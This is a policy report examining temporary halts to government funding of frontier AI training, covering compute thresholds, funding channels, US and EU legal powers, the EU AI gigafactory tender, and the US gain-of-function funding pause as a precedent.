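# Temporary moratoria on public funding for AI training compute: grounds and expiry conditions

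## What a public-funding moratorium on AI training is

A public-funding moratorium on AI training is a temporary halt to government money, or to the use of publicly owned resources, for frontier training runs. A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the largest scale of its time. During the moratorium, a ministry could not pay for such a run or lend a public supercomputer for it, but a company could still lawfully carry one out with its own chips and its investors' money. Governments have done this before in the life sciences, where they stopped paying for some research on embryos and on dangerous viruses but left privately funded work alone.

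People could favour a halt on grounds of safety, benefit or democratic deliberation. The safety argument is that a government should not help build systems that might cause catastrophic harm before anyone can show how to control them. The benefit argument is that the government would do more good by spending the money on something else. The deliberation argument is that citizens and their representatives should decide whether they want this technology to advance before the state pays to advance it.

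### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start with more or less random values. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment (a "token", roughly a short word) with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so engineers estimate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

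That total is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions typical regulatory figures of 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster of that speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, a little under 28 hours, if every chip ran at full speed. In practice the run takes longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

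Developers pay for all this because larger runs have reliably produced more capable models. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute behind top models has grown about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, doubling every five and a half months. One of the paper's eight authors works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, which is a reason for caution about the paper's warnings of danger. However, the growth figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, and the definitions are standard. Developers have since also learned to get better answers by using more compute when a model is in use. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a submission on California's AI policy, argue that training compute still matters because, for any fixed amount of compute at the time of use, models with more training compute tend to do better.

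A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Senator Josh Hawley's US bill of September 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would require developers to submit models above that threshold to testing by the Department of Energy.

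The funding rule counts training operations, although people fear what a model can do, because an official has to decide before signing the grant, when no model exists to test. The developer's plan already contains the parameters and tokens needed to estimate the FLOP. Tests of dangerous abilities appear to measure the risk more directly, though Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that testers can only look for failures they have thought of. Weil and colleagues add that compute is hard to disguise, and that developers will usually know whether they are above the threshold because the differences that matter are tenfold or more.

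A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better algorithms and distillation, the training of a small model on a large one's output, let developers build capable models below the threshold. And as frontier models use more compute, the threshold covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^25 threshold set in 2026 would cover a good deal of three-year-old technology. Weil and colleagues consider updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and they criticize the final draft of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, for having no way to update its threshold beyond an adjustment for inflation. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

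### Neighbouring measures

A development moratorium temporarily prohibits the activity itself, regardless of who funds it. The clearest current example is in a US bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The bill's main provision is a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, but it also includes a pause. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, work on systems at or above 10^25 operations would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also lists a "corporate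 death penalty" for companies.

A public-funding moratorium on AI training temporarily stops government agencies from supporting that training. No government appears to have adopted one. A hypothetical example would bar federal agencies, for two years, from funding the training of any model above 10^26 FLOP or providing computers for it. Agencies would ordinarily enforce the moratorium by refusing money or clawing it back, not through criminal penalties. A company could still train such a model at its own expense. Displacement is the share of the withdrawn public money that private or foreign money replaces. If displacement were complete, the moratorium would change who pays for frontier training but not how much of it happens.

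A permanent funding ban also leaves private activity alone, but it has no built-in end. Two Senate bills come close to this form in AI policy, though neither concerns training. Senator Ed Markey's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* would prohibit the use of federal funds to implement President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy framework. Senator Brian Schatz followed in March 2026 with a bill that, according to Congress.wiki's summary, would repeal the same order and bar federal money for carrying it out. A permanent ban on funding for frontier training would take the same form but apply to training instead of the executive order.

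Funding with safety conditions is the mildest of these measures because developers who meet the conditions still receive support. For example, a public computing centre might grant time for a large training run only to a developer who agreed to outside testing before release. But if no developer can meet a condition, it works as a moratorium that the government never had to announce or defend.

Temporary moratoria differ in what would end them. A sunset clause ends the rule on a stated date unless someone renews it, whereas a review clause only obliges a named body to assess the rule by a stated date. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill relies on a lifting condition, which ends the halt when a specified state of affairs occurs. The summary gives no date, so the pause would continue if Congress never funded the new department. The default on deadlock is what happens when the deciding body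 fails to decide, and under this bill the halt continues.

### The channels of public money

Government support for AI training can be overt or covert, a distinction that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, borrows from the law professor Cheryl Block. Overt support is cash and credit guarantees. Covert support, such as tax relief and looser regulation, helps a company without directing public funds to it. For a moratorium, the practical question is whether an auditor could trace the support to a particular training run.

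| Channel | What the public side provides | Link to a particular training run |
|---|---|---|
| Time on publicly owned machines | Hours on a public supercomputer | Easy: the operator's job records show who used how many chips, and for how long |
| Grants | Money for research | Fairly easy when the budget names the computing; hard when the grant supports a laboratory in general |
| Capital subsidies | Part of the cost of a data centre or its chips | Hard: one site runs many jobs for many years |
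| Loans and loan guarantees | Cheaper or safer credit | Hard: the credit backs a site or a company |
| Public land | A site, often at a low rent | Easy to link to the site, hard to link to a run |
| Tax exemptions | Revenue that the state forgoes | Very hard: there is no payment to follow |
| Procurement contracts | Payment for AI services | Easy for a model the government commissions; otherwise very hard |

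Machine time is the clearest case because the public body owns the computers. It can multiply chips by hours by speed to see whether a job will cross the threshold, and refuse the job before it starts. Machine time is also the channel where a halt is most likely to affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* (Duffy and Elbaum, 2025) describes how the National Center for Supercomputing Applications gives thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to computing that large companies would otherwise monopolise. The centre does this for about $10 million a year, with support from the National AI Research Resource, and Duffy and Elbaum want the government to spend more on such access. A moratorium would need a carve-out (an express exemption) for this work unless the threshold were high enough to leave most of it unaffected.

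A moratorium is hard to apply to data centre subsidies because a government may grant them years before anyone decides what to train there, and the private operator owns the records of the jobs run there. For new subsidies, the government can require in the contract that the operator do no training run above the threshold during the moratorium and give access to the records that prove it. For old subsidies, it would have to renegotiate. Tax exemptions are harder still, since a company that pays no sales tax on its chips receives no payment that an auditor could trace. In the United States, many of these exemptions come from states, so a halt on federal spending would not affect them.

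Public money spent on procurement is very hard to trace to AI training. When an agency buys access to a chatbot, its payment joins the company's other revenue, some of which pays for the next training run. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count government contracts among the industry's public supports, and in this loose sense they are right. But a moratorium that covered every such contract would mean refusing to buy from any company that trains frontier models, which is a much broader policy than most people would take a funding halt to mean. Drafters probably have to accept a narrower rule, limited to money and resources that the government provides *for* a frontier run. They would also have to accept that money is fungible, so a subsidy for a company's office building frees the company's own cash for training in a way no accounting rule will catch.

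### Who can stop the money

In the United States, Congress holds the power to spend. It usually halts funding through an appropriations rider, a condition in a yearly spending law that bars the use of that law's funds for a stated purpose. Congress has renewed one on embryo research every year since the 1990s. A rider covers only the money in its own act and expires automatically with that act. It does not affect tax exemptions, which involve no appropriation. Congress can also pass a free-standing statute, as Markey and Schatz propose, and set how long it lasts.

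The president's position is weaker. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose that Congress cancel money it has appropriated, and withhold that money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not agree, the agencies must release the money. A president may also delay spending for a few other reasons, such as to provide for contingencies or to save money through greater efficiency, but not because of disagreement with the policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checks compliance.

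The federal grant freeze of 2025 tested these limits. On 27 January Matthew Vaeth, acting director of the White House budget office, ordered agencies to pause the disbursement of federal grants and loans from the following afternoon. He presented the pause as temporary, to allow time to decide how best to use the funds, and his office listed some 2,600 programmes for review. It was unclear what the order covered. Payments to individuals were supposedly exempt, yet Medicaid portals went down and preschools could not claim their reimbursements. Minutes before the deadline Judge Loren AliKhan, in Washington, blocked the pause for awards already open. The budget office withdrew the memo the next day, but the White House press secretary announced that the freeze was still in force. Both AliKhan and Judge John McConnell, who heard a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia in Rhode Island,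 declined to treat the matter as closed.

Both judges issued preliminary injunctions, AliKhan on 25 February and McConnell on 6 March. AliKhan found no clear statutory basis for such a broad power. McConnell wrote that the administration had "put itself above Congress". An appeals court had already refused the government's emergency request to suspend McConnell's earlier order. By August 2025, judges and the Government Accountability Office had found several other freezes and grant terminations unlawful.

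In September 2025, however, in a separate dispute over about $4 billion of foreign aid (*Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*), the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding the money for the time being. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from suing to enforce those appropriations. The order cast doubt on who can sue the president for withholding money that Congress has told him to spend, but it did not settle whether he may withhold it.

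A president who wanted a moratorium on frontier training would therefore be wise to design it very differently from the 2025 freeze. Congress often gives an agency a sum for AI research and lets the agency choose the projects. The agency can then reject new proposals above a compute threshold and spend the money on other AI research without impounding any funds. Its legal position would be much weaker if it stopped payments on existing awards or withheld money that Congress had set aside for a particular large machine.

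The European Union has no yearly rider of this kind. It funds research through seven-year programmes within a long-term budget, currently 2021 to 2027, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) adopt a regulation for each programme. The regulation for Horizon Europe, the main research programme, already lists a few fields that the programme may not finance, including reproductive cloning. Excluding frontier training in the same way would require either amending the regulation, which would be slow, or writing the exclusion into the regulations for the next period, which begins in 2028. The Commission could act more quickly by leaving frontier training out of the next work programme, which it writes, subject to a committee of member states, to set out which topics are open for bids.

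National subsidies fall under state-aid law. A member state must often notify the Commission and wait for approval before subsidising a company. The Commission judges the aid mainly by its effect on competition and trade, so it has no obvious way to refuse a subsidy on the ground that the resulting model might be dangerous. State-aid law does not require governments to subsidise anyone, so a national parliament can stop its own spending on frontier training at any time, subject to existing contracts.

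### Whether anyone has proposed one

A search of American measures up to November 2026 found no bill, budget amendment or rider that would bar public money for frontier training specifically. The search did not cover party programmes or foreign legislatures, so such a proposal may exist elsewhere.

American legislators have instead mostly proposed regulating developers. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveyed bills including the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. Both would apply to companies whether or not they had ever received public funding. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction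 of new data centers* (2026) would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The summary of his later bill with Casar contains no bar on public funding either, although a complete pause would make one redundant while it lasted.

The two bills aimed at Trump's executive order do restrict funding. Markey's, introduced on 17 December 2025, had nine Democrats, one independent and no Republicans as co-sponsors, according to *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025*, a page from the science-policy news service FYI. The bills show that American legislators are willing to use funding bars in AI policy, but both would protect the states' freedom to regulate, and a frontier laboratory could not directly lose money under either.

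The politics of AI have shifted, though not obviously towards a funding halt. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) rated it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI, regulate it and ban superintelligence, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Landes doubts that the party would unite behind the bill. The bill was still in committee in both chambers, and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

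Nobody in Washington seems to have proposed the milder measure, and any explanation is a guess. Legislators who think frontier training could end in catastrophe have little reason to restrict only the publicly funded part. People who care most about public computing, like Duffy and Elbaum, tend to see it as a counterweight to the large companies and want more of it. A public-funding moratorium would need supporters who doubt that frontier AI should advance now but are not ready to ban it.

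## The public computing programmes a moratorium would reach

The European Union has the clearest plan to spend public money on frontier training. In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that governments would partly pay for. By mid-November nobody had signed a contract to build one, so a moratorium could still prevent the spending. The United States and Britain also run public computers for AI, mainly for science.

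### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU already has AI factories, which are supercomputers with staff who help researchers and companies use them for AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European states buy supercomputers together, has been setting these up since 2024. There are 19 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The most powerful uses JUPITER, a machine at Jülich in Germany with an estimated capacity of around 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing AI computers. JUPITER cost about €500 million, half paid by the EU and half by German federal and state governments.

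*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, in force since 20 January 2026, is the legal basis for the gigafactories. National ministers in the Council of the European Union adopted it on a proposal from the Commission. They had to consult the European Parliament but did not need its consent, so a moratorium written into this regulation would have a shorter legislative procedure than one written into Horizon Europe.

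Training frontier models is an explicit purpose of the gigafactories. In the regulation's preamble, the ministers describe the best AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". They expect the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors, which the gigafactories are meant to supply. The regulation also permits free computing time for competitively selected European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", if the results are widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

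The tender seeks up to four medium-sized sites, each with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and up to three larger ones, each with at least 100,000. If all seven go ahead, they would have at least 600,000 in total. Bidders can build in two phases, and a medium-sized site needs only 25,000 processors in the first, according to Agence Europe. A first phase of that size would produce a machine about as large as JUPITER.

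### Who pays, and for what

The advertised total for the EU's AI Gigafactories is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion is public. A medium-sized site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, and a larger site twice as much. Across seven sites, the EU's share comes to €1 billion and then €4 billion, which the participating states must at least match. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital-policy organisation, points out that only the first €1 billion of EU money is committed. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments have yet to agree.

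The regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so the combined public share is 34% if the states match it exactly. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the operating costs. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports, citing anonymous industry sources, that the 34% excludes buildings, electricity and staff, which would put the public share of a gigafactory's full cost well below a third.

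The regulation allows the Joint Undertaking up to €4.12 billion from the current EU budget for all its work, including ordinary supercomputers. A little over half comes from the Digital Europe Programme and about two-fifths from Horizon Europe, so a moratorium that covered only Horizon Europe would miss most of the money.

The regulation lets governments either help pay for the equipment or promise in advance to buy computing time. The tender uses the second method, so the public money is nearly as easy to trace as time on a publicly owned machine. Each gigafactory's host organisation must report every January on how the EU's hours were used, and the Joint Undertaking's governing board sets the conditions for using them. The board could probably bar frontier training runs from using those hours without a new law, since the regulation permits free computing time for frontier models but does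 not require it.

The remaining hours are harder to cover. Open Future quotes the tender's description of public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases make the project less risky for investors. A rule limited to the public hours would not cover a company that trained a frontier model entirely on hours it had bought itself, even though the site might not exist without the public guarantee.

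### Users, and the delays of 2026

The intended users are researchers, public authorities and companies, particularly small ones. Public bodies get the EU's computing hours free, as do small and growing companies for their own innovation work. The regulation requires the governing board to monitor how the hours are divided among types of user, but not among training, science and safety research. The sources relayed by Fakti.bg say the tender requires a site's computing to be split equally between training models and running them.

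The consortium can sell the rest of the capacity to customers anywhere in the world. According to Open Future, the tender lets hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, act as anchor customers. The services these companies sell on to their own users may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions, which are meant to keep operations and data under European control.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Under an earlier plan, the Commission was to select sites by the end of 2025, but the tender's original deadline was 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Consortia preparing projects of several billion euros have little reason to submit three weeks early, so the lack of bids is less serious than it sounds.

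On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. That notice kept the 3 December deadline for the larger sites, although El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December.

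Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable". ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that she still hoped the projects could begin within a year. Operators would have up to 18 months from signature to start operating, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to train anything before 2028. A two-year moratorium adopted at the end of 2026 could expire at about the time the machines were ready, so it would need to cover the contracts signed in the meantime to have any effect.

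### American and British machines

The National AI Research Resource in the United States mostly provides access to existing computers. A federal task force proposed in January 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later, with computing time from other agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Its users are mainly academic researchers and teachers, most of whom need a tiny fraction of the computing used in a frontier training run.

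The Genesis Mission is closer to the frontier. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a single platform for AI-assisted science. The order depends on congressional appropriations. The department announced about $320 million of related investments that December. The purposes include training foundation models (large models that others can adapt), though for scientific work in fields such as materials and fusion energy.

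In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A moratorium based on a FLOP threshold would apply to a model of fusion plasma as well as to a chatbot, so it might stop a large scientific run on Solstice unless the drafters added a carve-out.

Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed. The government promised in July 2025 to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, as part of a computing plan worth up to £2 billion. It has also promised priority access for its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It is unclear how the British and American programmes divide their computing time among training, science and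 safety research.

### The largest run a public machine could complete in 90 days

The number of chips in a public machine is enough for a rough estimate of the largest training run it could complete. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40%. It puts Colossus, a private machine built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second from 200,000 chips, or 10^15 per chip. Most of those chips were H100s, so the same figure can be used for H100-equivalents.

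JUPITER's 24,000 chips, at 10^15 operations per second each, have a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 9.6 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation. Over ninety days (7,776,000 seconds), the largest run comes to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The other figures below use the same method.

| Machine | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
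| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5.4 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 53 |
| JUPITER (EU) | 2.4 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 12 |
| El Capitan (US) | 4.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 6.6 |
| Medium-sized gigafactory, planned minimum | 7.5 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.9 |
| Larger gigafactory, planned minimum | 1.0 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 |
| Solstice (US), as announced | 2.3 × 10^20 | 7.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 |
| Colossus (private), March 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 |

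The speed for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is based on Pilz and colleagues' finding that it had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme, so it is unlikely to be set aside for 90 days to train a chatbot. The figure for Solstice is based on the assumption that a Blackwell chip is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100.

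All these figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers now do, could almost double them. Sharing a machine lowers them by a much larger factor. If JUPITER's operators gave one project a tenth of the machine for 90 days, the project could complete only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

JUPITER's maximum is nearly four times the outside estimate for GPT-4 but about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate of around 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier runs have probably grown a good deal since then. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, and if that rate continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be above 3 × 10^27. This extrapolation suggests that even a larger gigafactory could complete only about a tenth of a frontier run in 90 days.

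The planners' ambitions were higher than this. EuroHPC JU's draft slides from 2025 described models with "tens of trillions of parameters". By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training a model of 10 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents nearly six months. Developers can reduce the compute needed with designs that use only part of the model for each token, but they would normally also want far more than one token per parameter, which would increase it.

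Whether a moratorium affects these machines therefore depends on how its threshold is worded. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a long run on JUPITER, and one of 10^26 would cover a long run at a gigafactory. A threshold that rose with the largest private runs might cover neither. The rule would also have to count the whole run, not only the publicly funded operations. A 34% public share of a larger gigafactory for 90 days comes to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the higher threshold, so a developer could easily stay under it if only that share counted.

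### How much AI computing is public

Public machines, those owned by governments and universities, make up a small part of the world's AI computing. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the public share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest was in mixed ownership or in private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from government. A gigafactory would fall into this mixed group if the advertised public contribution, €10 billion out of €30 billion, were accurate. It would count as private if public money turned out to cover less than a quarter of the full cost.

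The team built its dataset from company announcements, published supercomputer rankings, records of notable AI models and web searches. A system qualified if it had chips suited to AI training, stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started. The team found about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025 and added 225 older ones. It calculated the shares from 470 of them.

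By its own estimate, the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the 15% figure for the public share is probably too high. But that share has fallen so far that missing machines are unlikely to explain the drop.

According to a newer Epoch AI figure, which measures something slightly different, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes other companies as well as governments, so the public share is below 29%. Epoch AI's growth rates for the older dataset are 1.8 times a year for public clusters and 2.7 for private ones. If both continued, the public share would, by a rough estimate, have fallen below 10% by late 2026.

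Most frontier developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Governments can rent chips too, so a moratorium that applied only to publicly owned machines would not cover public money spent on commercial cloud services.

The spending figures are even more lopsided. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day, according to Tom's Hardware. At the exchange rate used by DW, the €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories is worth about $11 billion, which is less than six days of the four companies' spending. The €1 billion that the EU has committed equals about 14 hours of it. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' total includes warehouses, offices and computers that serve customers, but a European halt would still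 remove very little of the money behind frontier AI worldwide.

### Why governments want more, and why critics doubt it

Advocates of public computing do not generally expect to outspend these companies. In the United States their main concern, as it is for Duffy and Elbaum, is access for university researchers. That access also matters to people who worry about safety, since academics who want to study how large models work need somewhere to run them.

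In Europe, independence is more prominent. The *Tender Specifications* promise companies and public authorities that their data and models will stay under their own control, outside the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. In the 2026 regulation, the ministers also predict that regions able to develop frontier models at scale will lead in innovation and attract the best scientists. An advocate who accepts this would see a moratorium as a decision to fall further behind. The initial response seemed to support the plan, although it consisted of expressions of interest, which committed nobody to pay for anything. Virkkunen says the Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 sites.

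The independence would be incomplete in any case. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips would still be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Open Future objects that the customers with enough demand to make the sites profitable will probably include the American companies Europe wants to depend on less. It also argues that building this far ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that need enormous computing power, which researchers and companies might not otherwise have chosen.

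The industry sources relayed by Fakti.bg doubt that enough customers exist for the training half of the capacity. They say that very few European companies want to rent computers to train their own models, and that about 30% of current demand is for training and 70% for running models. The sources are anonymous and have an interest in easier terms, so their figures should be treated with some caution. If the sources are right, private customers would not fully replace the withdrawn public money, and a moratorium could reduce large-scale training in Europe while barely changing the world total.

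## The US pause on funding gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The closest precedent for a moratorium on public funding of frontier AI training comes from virology. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments that could have made the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Laboratories could still lawfully do these experiments with private money. Officials expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them 38 months.

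### From ferrets to laboratory accidents

The dispute began in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. Two teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam worked with H5N1 itself, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison fitted an H5 surface protein to a human flu virus. Both teams passed their viruses from ferret to ferret, because ferrets catch flu much as people do, and both ended up with versions that needed only a few mutations to spread through the air. Defenders argued that surveillance teams would now know which mutations to look for. Critics feared that the viruses might escape or that the published papers would serve as instructions.

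The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, had to advise on whether to publish the papers. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board found legal and practical barriers to publishing them with parts removed, and eventually recommended publishing revised versions in full. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, later concluded that such research is very difficult to control at the publication stage and should be reviewed before it is funded.

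Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped these H5N1 experiments in 2012 and resumed them in 2013. That year the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring a review before it would fund proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It soon extended the requirement to a second bird flu, H7N9.

The federal laboratory accidents of 2014 reopened the question. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a CDC laboratory sent out a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office told the board that they had cast doubt on the safety assumptions behind funding decisions (NSABB, *Meeting Minutes*, 2014). Joseph Kanabrocki,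 a biosafety specialist on the board, objected that such mistakes could happen in any laboratory that handles pathogens. Kanabrocki was right about the cause, but Hebbeler's point was also reasonable because the harm from an accident depends on which virus gets out.

### What the government stopped

Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government would immediately stop releasing new funds for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more pathogenic (better at causing disease) or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. In a Q&A the following month, HHS added that "influenza" meant any flu virus, not only the highly pathogenic strains, and that computer modelling and work on isolated genes could continue.

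The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was necessary because a funder must decide before the experiment is done. Unlike a training run's FLOP, a mutation's effect on how well a virus spreads is often hard to predict. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist strongly opposed to moratoriums, complained to the board that the government had not defined the phrase.

HHS exempted work to characterise or test naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. A footnote allowed a further exception if the head of a funding agency determined that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". An investigator seeking this exception had to go first to the agency's programme staff, who would refer the case upwards if they thought it might qualify.

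Agencies told contractors to stop work already under way, but only asked grant holders to stop voluntarily. The government made the same request of laboratories with no federal funding. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, gave grant holders a stronger reason to comply. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out "continuation funding" as well as new grants. NIH usually pays a multi-year grant in yearly instalments, so a researcher who carried on could expect to lose the next one.

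NIH kept accepting applications for the paused research and told reviewers to note any gain-of-function work without letting it affect their scores. Programme officials could then help an applicant redirect funding to experiments outside the pause.

### A pause with no expiry date

The pause would last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. HHS estimated six months for the deliberation, ending with the board's recommendations, and three months to write, approve and publish the policy. The pause had no sunset clause, so it would continue if officials missed these dates or never agreed on a policy.

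| Stage | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, up to the board's final vote | 6 months | 19 months (to 24 May 2016) |
| Writing and adopting the policy | 3 months | 19 months (to 19 December 2017) |
| Whole pause | Under 12 months | 38 months |

The schedule slipped within five days. On 22 October 2014 Hebbeler told the board that its final recommendations were due around August 2015, about ten months after the pause began. At the same meeting Nicole Lurie, an assistant secretary at HHS, announced that the government would commission private firms to conduct formal risk and benefit assessments. HHS's original plan had provided for the board's deliberations and a scientific conference but set aside no time for a commissioned study.

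Before a contractor could carry out the study, the board had to advise on its design. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop in December 2014 to help. The board approved the resulting framework on 5 May 2015 (NSABB 2015). The contractor presented a detailed work plan in June, after the six months allowed for the entire deliberation had run out, and began delivering results to the board's working group in November. A public draft followed in December, the board discussed it in January 2016, and the National Academies held a second meeting in March. The board then revised its draft recommendations and approved them unanimously on 24 May.

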